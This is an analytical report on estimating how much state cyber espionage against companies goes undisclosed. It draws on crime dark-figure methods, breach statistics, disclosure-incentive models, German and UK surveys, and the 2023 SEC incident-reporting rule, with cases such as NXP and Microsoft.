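# Estimating how much cyber espionage goes undisclosed

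## How an intrusion enters or escapes the public count

Cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from other people's computers, usually by or for a state. Companies are targets as well as governments, since a foreign intelligence service may want a chip design, a negotiating position or the source code of a widely used product. Some cases become public through a company's announcement, a government accusation, a security firm's report or a journalist, but many never do. Estimating how often companies lose secrets this way therefore requires starting from a list of disclosed cases and working out how many are missing.

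An intrusion is any unauthorized entry into an organization's systems, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A compromise is an intrusion that gives the attacker working access to systems or data. Compromises are usually better to count, since an intruder ejected from a guest network within a minute has learned nothing. Published statistics often use neither definition. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a data breach as an incident in which unauthorized people gain access to sensitive, protected or confidential data. This excludes an attacker who controls a server but has not yet reached such data. The choice of definition changes the count considerably. According to *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, Verizon's data included more than 31,000 incidents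 but only about 22,000 confirmed breaches.

Criminologists call the number of crimes missing from a count its dark figure. The dark rate is the dark figure divided by all cases. If 40 compromises occurred and the public knows of 10, the dark figure is 30 and the dark rate is 75%. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) applies both terms to cyberattacks on Swiss companies. The dark figure depends on which count is used, because the police and newspapers may each know of cases that the other does not.

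### An old problem in crime statistics

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet set out this idea in *Recherches sur le penchant au crime aux différens ages*, a memoir he read to the Brussels Academy in July 1831 (often dated 1832; English translation, *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, 1984). He observed that courts know of only some offences, out of a total that nobody knows, and credited Alphonse de Candolle with noticing the difficulty. He thought the known share was close to one for murder, since people seldom vanish unnoticed, and possibly very low for theft. He wrote that the share depends on how actively courts pursue offenders, how well offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims know that anyone has wronged them. Nearly all of these factors lower the known share when a competent foreign spy steals from a company.

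In *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, Haverkamp (2020) traces the German word *Dunkelziffer* ("dark figure") to a 1908 work by Shigema Oba, a Japanese student of criminology.

Quetelet dealt with the unknown total by assuming that the ratio of known to unknown crime stays roughly constant, and he admitted that the crime statistics of his day would be worthless without this assumption. If it holds, a doubling of recorded thefts means a doubling of thefts. Haverkamp recounts that criminologists abandoned the assumption in the middle of the twentieth century. For intrusions, it is hard to believe even from one year to the next. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It reports that the victim organization itself discovered the first evidence in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.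 These are shares of cases that somebody discovered, so they don't give a detection rate, but they suggest that the discovery process changes over time. Bellert and colleagues stress that a recorded case requires both an attack and its discovery or reporting, and their estimator tries to separate the two. A rise in recorded cases can come from more attacks or from more discovery or reporting.

Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, compared police records with surveys of victims and concluded that the first thing to ask of any new source is which cases it tends to reveal, and only then how many. In their view, crime statistics consist of events that some institution has "defined, captured, and processed" as crimes. Their advice applies to every list of hacked companies. A law on customer data brings thefts of customer data to light, and a ransomware gang's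 web page exposes firms that refused to pay. Either source can double the length of a list without revealing any more espionage.

### Four levels and a product

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, describe American data breaches as an iceberg with four levels. The bottom level is breaches that the affected organization has not detected. The second is breaches it has detected but told no one about, and the third is breaches it has reported to customers or an authority but that the public has not heard about. The tip is public breaches. A breach has to move up one level at a time, and some stop at each boundary.

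An engineer may know of an intrusion that management does not, so it can be unclear whether the organization has detected it. In a 2023 Keeper Security survey cited by Bellert and colleagues, 41% of participants said that incidents had gone unreported even inside the organization.

There is better evidence on breaches that are notified but never publicized. In 2014 the attorneys general of four US states published the breach letters they received. Those letters accounted for about 40% of all the breaches on the national list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit organization, though the four states had only 14% of American firms. If firms everywhere suffered and notified breaches at the same rate, the full list would have been nearly three times as long. That estimate is too crude because states differ in their industries and laws, and a regression by Bisogni and colleagues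 that allows for these differences implies a smaller gap. In the first quarter of 2017, the Dutch data protection authority received 2,300 notifications, more than Bisogni and colleagues' highest annual estimate for the whole United States. European authorities were not publishing notifications at the time.

Even public counts of breaches differ. For 2014, the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which has similar rules for inclusion, listed 330.

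The four levels translate into a product:

**public count = total compromises × detection rate × share notified to anyone × share made public**

Each share applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. The detection rate is the share of compromises that the victim discovers or learns about from someone else. Multiplying the last two shares gives the disclosure rate, the share of detected compromises that become public under the victim's name. Multiplying all three shares gives the visibility rate, the share of all compromises that the public can count. The dark rate is one minus the visibility rate.

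Here is an invented example. Spies compromise 100 companies. Half of the companies find out, which leaves 50 cases. Of those 50 companies, 40% notify somebody, which leaves 20, and a quarter of the 20 cases become public:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5

The visibility rate is 5% and the dark rate is 95%. The total is the 5 public cases times the multiplier, which is 1/0.05, or 20.

Estimates often use a smaller multiplier instead, based only on the disclosure rate. In the example, that rate is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, so dividing by it scales the 5 public cases up to 50. This counts only the compromises that victims know about and misses the other 50. Criminologists make a similar distinction. Haverkamp separates the relative dark figure, which researchers can uncover by asking victims or offenders, from the absolute dark figure, which surveys cannot reach because the people involved did not recognize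 the crime, have forgotten it or will not talk about it. If security chiefs answered a survey with perfect honesty, it would reveal the cases they had kept quiet about but none of those they had never noticed.

Errors in the shares also compound. The analyst in the example assumed shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which give a multiplier of 20. If the true shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the multiplier is about 42, and if they are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it is about 11. Nobody knows these shares for espionage to within ten percentage points, so low and high estimates should differ by at least a factor of about four.

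The product has another weakness, the one Biderman and Reiss had in mind. A rate measured on a mix of cases is safe to use only on the same mix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 ransomware attacks and 100 espionage compromises, and that 40 of the ransomware attacks and 2 of the espionage compromises become public. In total, 42 of 200 cases are public, so the multiplier is 4.8. Applying it to the 2 public espionage cases gives an estimate of about 10, when the right answer is 100.

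Cases also do not always go through these stages in order. An outsider detected the intrusion first in 34% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and a journalist may publish before the company has notified anyone. The calculation still holds if "notified" means that somebody outside the firm and its contractors knows.

### Why espionage drops out at every level

Ransomware is hard to miss because it encrypts the victim's files, which stops systems working, and leaves a note demanding money for the key. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 14% of cases of all kinds. A spy gains nothing by contacting the victim and loses a source of information if anyone notices the intrusion. Mandiant reports that criminal groups in 2025 sought immediate impact, while espionage groups tried to stay in the network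 for as long as they could, working from unmonitored devices at its edge and using functions already built into it.

Investigators call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery "dwell time". The median across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days. Endigest's automated summary of the findings gives 122 days for espionage cases combined with those of North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Even that figure understates how long intruders go undetected, because it includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

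Most data breaches aim at personal information for resale and eventual use in fraud, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Stolen personal data therefore tends to resurface as fraud, which banks and cardholders can try to trace back to a breach. A stolen design that ends up in a state laboratory produces no fraud to trace. It may appear years later in a rival product, if at all, and by then there are other possible explanations for the resemblance.

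A company that finds an intruder may still be unable to tell what was stolen. Lukosiute and colleagues note that victims of economic espionage face long uncertainty about what the thieves took, how they might use it and what it will cost. That uncertainty matters for notification because the American state laws that Bisogni and colleagues studied require a company to inform customers whose personal data a breach may have exposed. An intruder who copies source code or the chief executive's correspondence may not touch any customer data, in which case these laws don't require the company to notify customers and the attorney general has no notice to publish. Other duties can apply, such as those to investors, but they depend on different facts.

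Customers also tell the press about breaches. Bisogni and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of consumers had heard of a breach from another source before the official notice reached them. They also found that in states where the law neither required notice to credit agencies nor led the attorney general to publish letters, the median public breach involved 2,929 records or more, larger than in states with either channel. They took this as a sign that customers were telling the press, since a bigger breach affects more people who might talk. If an espionage victim sends no letters, there are no notified customers who might talk, and the victim's name doesn't appear on a leak page, where ransomware gangs list victims who refuse to pay.

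Some spying does become public, because governments accuse foreign services and security firms win customers by exposing well-known spying groups. But these accounts often describe the attackers' methods in detail without naming the victims, so they add little to a count of companies. When a spying operation takes personal data, the victim falls under the same notification laws as any other breach victim. Public lists of espionage cases therefore probably overrepresent thefts of personal data relative to thefts of designs or code alone.

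### What counts as one case

The formula does not define what the total counts, which matters when a report exposes a spying operation without naming most of its victims. In another invented case, one group of spies runs a single campaign, a series of intrusions with a common purpose, against ten firms. It breaks into nine of them once each. The tenth evicts the intruders but is broken into again the following year. The campaign becomes public, but only two firms are named, with one intrusion each.

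| Unit of counting | Total | Public | Dark rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Victim firm | 10 | 2 | 80% | 5 |
| Separate intrusion | 11 | 2 | 82% | 5.5 |
| Firm-year with a compromise | 11 | 2 | 82% | 5.5 |

A count of campaigns can correctly show that none stayed hidden even when four in five of the affected firms are missing from the public count. Applying a multiplier calculated for firms to a list of campaigns therefore produces a number that estimates neither the total number of firms nor the total number of campaigns.

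A firm-year is one company observed for one year, and it is the natural unit for a rate. If the ten victims belong to an industry of 200 firms and the observer watches for two years, there are 400 firm-years, of which 11 contain a compromise, or 2.75%. If the second break-in had come in the same year as the first, the number would be 10 and the rate 2.5%. When an intruder enters in November and stays until March, the observer must choose whether to count only the year of entry or every year in which the intruder was present. Because espionage intrusions last a long time, the second rule can give a noticeably higher rate from the same events.

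Delays in notification also distort counts by year. In the letters that the four states published in 2014, an average of 102 days passed between the breach and the notice, and the notification process after discovery took an average of 44 days. A tally of compromises by year of entry therefore keeps growing long after the year ends, and the count for the most recent year is always too low.

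## Why victims of espionage stay silent

A stricter disclosure law can make companies reveal compromises they are hiding, but not those they have yet to find. A compromise can go undetected at first and then be concealed once the company finds it, as happened at the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

### Two long silences

Chimera, a hacking group that investigators link to China, was inside NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. Computable, a Dutch trade publication that summarized an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that the hackers broke into employees' accounts despite two-factor authentication and searched protected servers for chip designs. They compressed and encrypted mailboxes and network drives, then copied them to cloud services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. NXP noticed nothing for about two years. The first clue came from the airline Transavia, which found hackers in its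 reservation systems in autumn 2019. The security firm Fox-IT saw that they were connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters.

NXP knew about the hack from early 2020. It hired Fox-IT, warned suppliers such as ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and briefly mentioned the hack in its annual report for 2019. Its next two annual reports said it had suffered no material damage. *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of state-backed cyber operations, gives November 2023 as the date of report. Counting cases by that date would place this one about six years after the intruders arrived.

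Van Gerven reports in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that the Transavia hack, which involved personal data, became public at the time, while NXP kept its own hack quiet. Fox-IT wrote about the attacks in a blog post but identified the chipmaker only as a European semiconductor company. The same investigators worked on both cases, and the most obvious difference between them is the kind of data the hackers took. European data-protection law covers stolen passenger records but not stolen chip designs.

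Microsoft's silence lasted even longer. In early 2013 it discovered that hackers had broken into its internal database of bugs in its own software, including critical flaws it had not yet fixed. On 22 February it said in a short statement that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data, but it did not mention the database. Five former employees described the database breach to Reuters for *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (Menn, 2017). The hackers had also broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. Experts disagree about whether any government backed them, so the case may not be state espionage.

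Both companies made partial public admissions, Microsoft in February 2013 and NXP in its 2019 annual report. A researcher who accepts any public admission could list both cases from then on, but one who needs to know what the intruders took would have missed them for years.

### The case for keeping quiet

The argument that silence is usually the victim's best choice combines several claims, and some are much weaker than others.

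One reason victims stay silent is that disclosure is expensive. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne write that lawsuits follow the disclosure of an attack almost automatically. They suspect that litigation is the real reason companies stay silent, though companies usually say the attack was immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors. Customers may also leave. The cost in share price, however, looks small. In the 2018 study that the post summarizes, shares fell by an average of 0.33% in the three days after a company disclosed an attack, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies can also be sued when an outsider exposes the attack, so silence protects them from lawsuits only while the attack stays secret.

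If the victim stays silent, the public seldom finds out about a stolen design. In nearly half of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim first learned of the intrusion from somebody else, sometimes the attacker, but an outsider who warns the victim need not tell anyone else. Fox-IT, for example, left NXP's name out of its blog post. The risk of exposure adds up over time, but the executives who chose silence may have left by the time the secret leaks. If a secret has a 5% chance of leaking each year, it has about a 40% chance of leaking within ten years.

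Trade secrets are also hard to value, so companies can easily call their loss immaterial. SC Magazine's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that NXP confirmed the theft of intellectual property and said it had not told the public because there was little risk of anyone using the data to replicate its designs. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing the stolen files. A loss that is hard to value may still be large, and a rival can learn from a design without copying it. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, even if the company cannot put a price on it.

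There is less evidence that investigators ask victims to keep quiet. Police and intelligence services do sometimes want time to watch an intruder, but Amir, Levi and Livne looked for requests to delay disclosure among 47 attacks that companies had withheld and found none. Their sample contains mostly ordinary cybercrime, so counterintelligence cases may differ. Even in those cases, a request to wait until an investigation ends would not normally explain years of silence.

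A company with factories or customers in the country it suspects may fear losing access to that market if it makes an accusation. Victims do name countries when they can stay anonymous. In a survey for *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), a report by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 52% of affected firms traced at least one incident to China and 49% to Russia. But a company can disclose an intrusion without accusing anyone, as Microsoft did in February 2013, so fear of retaliation explains why some announcements are vague better than it explains why some companies announce nothing.

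Finally, the victim often cannot tell what the intruder took or how anyone has used it. Microsoft tried to find out by comparing the dates of attacks on other organizations with the dates when the flaws used in them had entered its database and when it had fixed them. It concluded that attackers had used flaws listed there but could have learned of them elsewhere. The former employees told Menn that this finding helped justify the decision not to disclose, but three of the five thought the finding had too little evidence behind it. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks began, but sophisticated attacks mostly cause no crashes, and the most sensitive computers are the least likely to send such reports.

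A company can disclose a breach despite this kind of uncertainty. An intruder got into a similar database at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which listed 10 severe flaws that Mozilla had not fixed. Mozilla published extensive details in 2015 and urged users to act.

The main reason for a company to stay silent about espionage is that the theft is unlikely to be exposed. The company has to weigh the harm from disclosing the theft against the consequences of being caught hiding it, and if the theft of its designs was well hidden, nobody may ever find out.

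### The threshold model

Victims can stay silent partly because investors cannot tell whether a company has an attack to disclose. If investors were certain that a manager was hiding bad news, they would assume the worst and mark the shares down, so any manager with milder news would gain by revealing it. But a silent company may simply not have been attacked. Silence can still lower the share price even if nobody discovers the attack, because investors know that companies hide bad news.

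Amir, Levi and Livne use a model of this situation that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors lower the price of every silent company a little, to allow for the chance that it is hiding something. The manager compares that discount with the fall that would follow disclosure, and discloses if

**loss from this attack < chance that a silent company is hiding an attack × average loss from hidden attacks**

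The threshold is the loss at which the two sides are equal. Managers reveal attacks milder than the threshold and hide the worse ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losses from attacks are spread evenly from 0 to 10% of the share price, and that investors see a 10% chance that any silent company is hiding an attack. Companies then disclose only attacks that would lower the price by less than about 0.5%, which is one attack in 20. The threshold falls there because hidden attacks lower the price by about 5.3% on average, and investors discount a silent company by a tenth of that. If investors' suspicion rises to 40%, the threshold rises to 2.5%, which is 40% of the new average hidden loss of 6.25%. A quarter of attacks then become public.

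Suspicion of 40% therefore does not mean that 40% of attacks are hidden. In the example, 75% are.

Espionage leaves few outward signs, so investors rarely have a specific reason to suspect a company of hiding it. In that case, the model predicts a threshold close to zero and almost no voluntary disclosure. It also assumes that managers care only about the current share price and that outsiders never uncover a hidden attack. The second assumption fits espionage better than most crime. But the model includes no penalty for breaking disclosure law, which a careful general counsel would weigh against staying silent.

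### Attacks that firms withheld and outsiders found

To test the model, Amir, Levi and Livne needed attacks that companies had hidden, but they could only use those that later became public. They combined records from Audit Analytics, a data vendor, with the VERIS Community Database, a collection of incident reports. The combined data covered 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed in the United States.

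In 143 cases the company announced the attack before any outsider did, or at the same time. Another 47 attacks counted as withheld because the company had known for at least two days without announcing the attack, and an outsider then discovered it. In the remaining 86 cases an outsider found the attack, and the company either maintained that it was immaterial or, in 30 cases, ignored the report.

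Over 30 trading days, shares fell by an average of 0.72% after a company disclosed an attack and by 3.56% after an outsider exposed one the company had withheld. Over three days, the falls were 0.33% and 1.47%. These figures are adjusted for overall market movements. Withheld attacks also scored slightly higher on a ten-point severity index, at 4.92 against 4.32 for disclosed ones. Companies' own published damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but these estimates cover only 13 withheld and 19 disclosed cases. Neither the difference in severity nor the difference in estimated damage is statistically significant at the 5% level.

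Companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14 for companies that disclosed attacks, and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Excluding attacks classed as immaterial, companies whose executives held more stock and options withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at companies whose executives held less. This is consistent with managers protecting the share price.

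The authors then estimated how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers speak. They assumed that losses from disclosed attacks range evenly between zero and the threshold, so that the threshold is twice their average. Dividing it by the average loss from withheld attacks gives the required suspicion:

2 × 0.72% / 3.56% = 40%

The three-day falls give 45%, and the companies' own damage estimates give 69%. Without the assumption of an even range, the 30-day figures support only a minimum of 20%. The published 40% is therefore a rough figure.

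If disclosure costs 0.72% and exposure costs 3.56%, as the same averages suggest, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below about 20%. The break-even point is probably higher, because the withheld attacks seem to have been worse than the disclosed ones and would have cost more than 0.72% to disclose. An espionage victim that expects a few percent chance of exposure would stay silent at either break-even point.

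It is less certain whether companies hide their worst attacks. A large theft affects more people who might talk, so the 47 attacks that surfaced may be unusually severe, while many minor attacks stay hidden. Amir, Levi and Livne tried to correct for this by comparing the number of publicly known breaches in each industry with the much larger number in Verizon's anonymous data, and using the ratio as the chance that an attack becomes known. Their results hardly changed, but a correction by industry cannot account for any difference in how often large and small thefts become known within the same industry.

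The price falls may also reflect anger at the concealment itself. Even after adjusting for the damage that companies reported, withheld attacks were associated with an extra fall of 2.3 percentage points over three days. A test that used differences in state disclosure laws to isolate the effect of concealment was largely inconclusive, because the estimates had opposite signs over the two periods.

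A larger problem is that hidden attacks look worse than disclosed ones only if the 86 attacks that companies called immaterial are counted separately. Outsiders found these attacks too, and the companies' shares rose by an average of 0.27% over the three-day period. Pooling them with the 47 withheld attacks gives an average fall of about 0.34% for all the attacks that outsiders exposed, almost the same as for disclosed attacks. There are reasons to keep the groups apart, because some companies in the immaterial group may have learned of the attack only when the outsider did, and the law did not require them to announce minor attacks. The evidence is stronger that some companies hid attacks that investors cared about once they learned of them.

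The study contains little about espionage in particular. Its examples are thefts of payment cards from the retailer Target and of passwords from LinkedIn, which came to light through customers, card companies or the hackers themselves. Its breakdown by type of attack puts stolen intellectual property in the same category as attacks that shut down services.

### What firms tell surveys

Surveys can reach companies that would never publicly announce a breach. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of these, 40% had reported their most disruptive incident to someone outside the organization. Among those that had not, 72% said the incident was not significant enough to report, 10% did not know whom to tell, 5% thought reporting would make no difference and 3% had dealt with it internally.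 Fear for the company's reputation was not among these leading reasons.

Even businesses that report incidents to someone other than their IT provider seldom tell the authorities. Of the 204 such businesses in the survey, 26% told a bank or card company, 6% told the police and less than 0.5% told the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

These answers mostly concern incidents very unlike espionage. In *When do businesses report cybercrime?*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) pooled three earlier rounds of the same survey, from 2018 to 2020, and found that fraudulent emails made up 57% of the most disruptive incidents. A business that deletes such an email has little to report and no reason to keep it secret. In the pooled data, 39.5% of victims had told someone outside the company, but only 8.0% had told a public authority. Public declarations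 made up 0.07% of the answers about who had been told. That is one or two companies at most, far too few to support a multiplier.

Kemp and colleagues also found that businesses were more likely to report an incident when it had harmed them. A firm with frozen computers or an emptied account needs help, which it can get from a bank or the police without telling investors. Companies can therefore report their worst attacks and still hide them from investors. Espionage usually does no immediate harm of this kind, so its victims lack the usual motive for reporting but still have reason not to alarm investors.

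German surveys ask about espionage directly, and their results differ enormously.

| Survey | Who answered | What makes a firm a victim | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, 2026 | Firms with at least 10 employees | Theft, industrial espionage or sabotage | 12 months | 67% certain, another 29% suspect it |
| Glitz and colleagues, 2025 | Establishments of all kinds | An espionage attack | 5 years | 9% |
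| WISKOS, 2018 | Small and medium-sized firms | Espionage | Ever | About 30%; about 50% have had suspicions |

*Befragung zu Industrie- und Wirtschaftsspionage in Deutschland* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) took the 9% from a large panel survey run by Germany's Institute for Employment Research. WISKOS was a joint project of research institutes and police agencies, and Hannover Messe's *Manuals aim to protect SMEs against industrial espionage* summarizes its results. A survey by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI (2018) found that at least one establishment in ten was affected. The institute called this a minimum because it covers only incidents that a firm could plainly recognize. It attributed the wide spread between surveys to wording. Surveys that ask about data leaks or unwanted outflows of information get higher figures than those that ask about spying.

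Bitkom's definition is the broadest. Its respondents most often report or suspect the theft of computers or phones (60%), which may have nothing to do with secrets. 30% are certain that business data was stolen digitally, and another 15% suspect it. The share of firms that only suspected an incident of any kind rose from 10% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while the share that were certain fell from 87% to 67%. Bitkom describes this as a growing dark field, but its upper estimate of the damage counts only 10% of firms as suspected victims, the average for 2021 to 2025, instead of the new 29%.

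The figure from Glitz and colleagues is the most useful starting point for estimating a rate, since it covers only espionage. About half of the suspected cases in their data were hacking. If half of the 9% were victims of hacking, each in only one of the five years, roughly 0.9% of establishments noticed or suspected an attack in any one year. The true rate must be higher if firms miss many attacks, and it may be very different for companies that foreign services most want to steal from.

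Bitkom's survey also suggests that firms' awareness of state spying depends on what governments tell them. Among affected firms, 37% attributed at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service, up from 20% in 2024. Among firms with clues about the culprit, the share that had received information from the authorities rose from 24% to 50% over the same two years. Much of the increase in attributed cases could therefore have come from more warnings rather than more spying.

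## What disclosure laws changed, above all the 2023 SEC rule

American breach-notification laws, which mostly concern personal data, seldom cover stolen designs or source code. Before 2023, listed companies had a general duty to tell investors about important facts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 on how that duty applied to hacking. Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings at the time, writes in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that companies' practices still remained inconsistent.

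In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two for a rule that requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within days, whatever kind of data the intruder reached. In principle the rule could expose espionage that breach-notification laws miss. By mid-2026 a few dozen companies had reported material incidents under it, and at least three of them were victims of state espionage.

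### How the rule works

According to the law firm Wilson Elser, the rule covers all companies that must file reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which are mostly companies with publicly traded shares. The duty to report incidents began on 18 December 2023, or on 15 June 2024 for smaller companies. The securities lawyer Dave Lynn (2023) explains that foreign companies must send the SEC information on a material incident if they disclose or publicize it in another country, to a stock exchange or to their security holders. A foreign company that has kept an incident private therefore does not have to report it to the SEC. Most privately owned companies are exempt from the rule, even if they hold valuable secrets.

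The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them, as quoted by the law firm Hunton. This definition is closer to an intrusion than to a compromise. Because related occurrences count as one incident, a single filing can cover several break-ins by the same group.

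The company must then decide whether the incident is material. The SEC kept the test that the Supreme Court has used since 1976, under which a fact counts as material if there is a good chance that reasonable investors would take it into account or that it would significantly change the "total mix" of what investors know. Hunton explains that a company judges future consequences by both how likely they are and how large they would be. If a stolen design has a 10% chance of costing its owner $500 million, the expected loss is $50 million. That would probably matter to investors in a company that earns $100 million a year, but much less to investors in one that earns $20 billion. The largest companies can therefore lose very valuable secrets without having to report it.

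An ordinary criminal attack shows how high the materiality threshold can be. In June 2024, criminals attacked CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers. CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC* reports that CDK's parent company, Brookfield Business Partners, expected no material impact despite paying a $25 million ransom.

Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, tells companies to consider more than financial harm when judging whether an incident is material. They should also consider harm to their reputation, their competitiveness and their relations with customers and suppliers, as well as possible lawsuits and investigations. Of these factors, competitiveness best fits the theft of a design. But a rival may need years to benefit from the design, and the managers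 who judge the harm have reasons not to disclose it.

Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies announce important events between their regular reports. The four days run from the decision, however long ago the company discovered the intruder. If a company finds an intruder on 2 March 2026 and decides on Monday 16 March that the incident is material, it must file by Friday 20 March. If it decides that the incident is immaterial, Item 1.05 does not require a report.

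The company must make this decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but the rule sets no number of days. According to a law firm's summary republished on JD Supra, companies may not simply wait for their investigation to end. The SEC gives the example of an incident that affects a company's "crown jewels", its most important systems or information. The company may know enough to call such an incident material before it knows the full extent. A theft of core trade secrets could fit that example if the company can tell that the intruder reached them.

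The filing describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. If it doesn't yet know the impact, it says so and amends the filing within four business days of finding out.

The Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay of up to 60 days is possible on national security grounds, according to another law firm's note on JD Supra. These delays total up to 120 days, although Lynn notes that the SEC can grant more time by special order. A material incident can therefore go undisclosed for several months at the government's request.

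Companies also have limited reason to fear penalties for filing late. Lynn points out that a company that files late can still use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities, and that the rule gives limited protection from liability under the main anti-fraud provision. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a regulatory compliance website, reported after two years of filings that the SEC had not yet brought an enforcement action over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report.

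In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over older statements about how they had been affected by SUNBURST, the 2020 operation in which Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. Hunton reports that the SEC found one of them had minimized the attack in a Form 8-K by leaving out what kind of code the intruder had taken and how many encrypted credentials it had accessed. The SEC can review what a company files, but it needs a leak or a tip to learn of an intrusion that the company never mentioned.

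### The guidance of May 2024

At first, many companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents that they said had done no material harm. On 21 May 2024 Gerding asked companies to reserve the item for incidents they had judged material, and to report those they considered immaterial or had not yet judged under another item, such as Item 8.01 ("other events"). Reports under Item 8.01 are voluntary, but if a company later decides that such an incident is material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days.

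The statement has no legal force, but SEC staff followed it up with letters to companies. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year of filings, counts 14 between 24 May and 26 July 2024. In some, the staff asked why a company had used Item 1.05 if it had not found the incident material. AT&T replied that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe, and the staff disagreed. Hunton found that several companies later made much the same argument without further objection.

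This dispute affects when companies must report stolen trade secrets. A company might believe that investors would want to know about the theft of its most important design, yet be unable to identify any harm so far. Item 1.05 would cover that theft under AT&T's reading, but under the staff's reading it would not do so until the company can point to a reasonably likely impact.

### How many companies have filed

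Several law firms and data services count the filings. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) is the earliest, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) covers the months around the guidance. The most recent are a Debevoise tally that ComplianceHub.Wiki summarizes and the edgar.tools database *Cybersecurity Disclosures*.

| Period | Source | Companies under Item 1.05 | Companies under Item 8.01 |
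|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 28 March 2024 | Debevoise | 11 | not given |
| 18 December 2023 to 5 December 2024 | Hunton | 24 | not given |
| 18 December 2023 to 11 February 2025 | Debevoise | 26 | 34 (during 2024) |
| April 2024 to early 2025 | Greenberg Traurig | 15 | 26 |
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2026 | Debevoise, in ComplianceHub.Wiki | 29 | 50 |
| December 2023 to 15 June 2026 | edgar.tools | 48 | not given |

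The two 2026 counts are too far apart for a few weeks' difference to explain. The lower one is hard to believe as a total up to May 2026, because it is only three companies higher than Debevoise's figure from 15 months before. F5, a maker of networking equipment, filed under Item 1.05 in October 2025, and Trio-Tech, CareCloud, Bitcoin Depot, Stryker, CB Financial Services and West Pharmaceutical Services filed between mid-March and mid-May 2026. If none of these seven was among Debevoise's 26, the total had reached at least 33. The lower count may stop earlier than its publication date. The database has 71 entries for 48 companies, and some entries are probably amendments, so the number of companies is the better guide to the number of incidents.

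The May 2024 guidance changed which item companies used to report incidents more than how often they reported them. Debevoise counts 17 companies under Item 1.05 before the guidance and nine between then and the end of 2024, a fall from about 3.3 a month to 1.2. Under Item 8.01, the number rose from six in the first months of 2024 to 28 in the rest of the year. Three companies used both items after the guidance. Counting each of them once, about 4.5 companies a month reported an incident under either item before the guidance and 4.6 after it. A researcher who counted only Item 1.05 would have seen disclosures drop by nearly two thirds.

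It is less clear how much the rule increased disclosure. According to CyberScoop, a study by the law firm Paul Hastings found 60% more disclosures of incidents to the SEC since the rule took effect. More attacks could account for part of that rise, since the study has no comparison group of similar companies outside the rule. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025), however, found far fewer new filings than the growing risk of ransomware and other attacks would suggest.

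Some very large breaches never appeared on a Form 8-K. Board Cybersecurity's *Cybersecurity Incident Reports* lists no 8-K for a breach affecting more than 35.8 million Comcast customers, reported on the day the rule took effect, or for a 2019 AT&T breach affecting 73 million current or former customers, reported in March 2024. Both became known through other channels, which were available largely because the data was personal.

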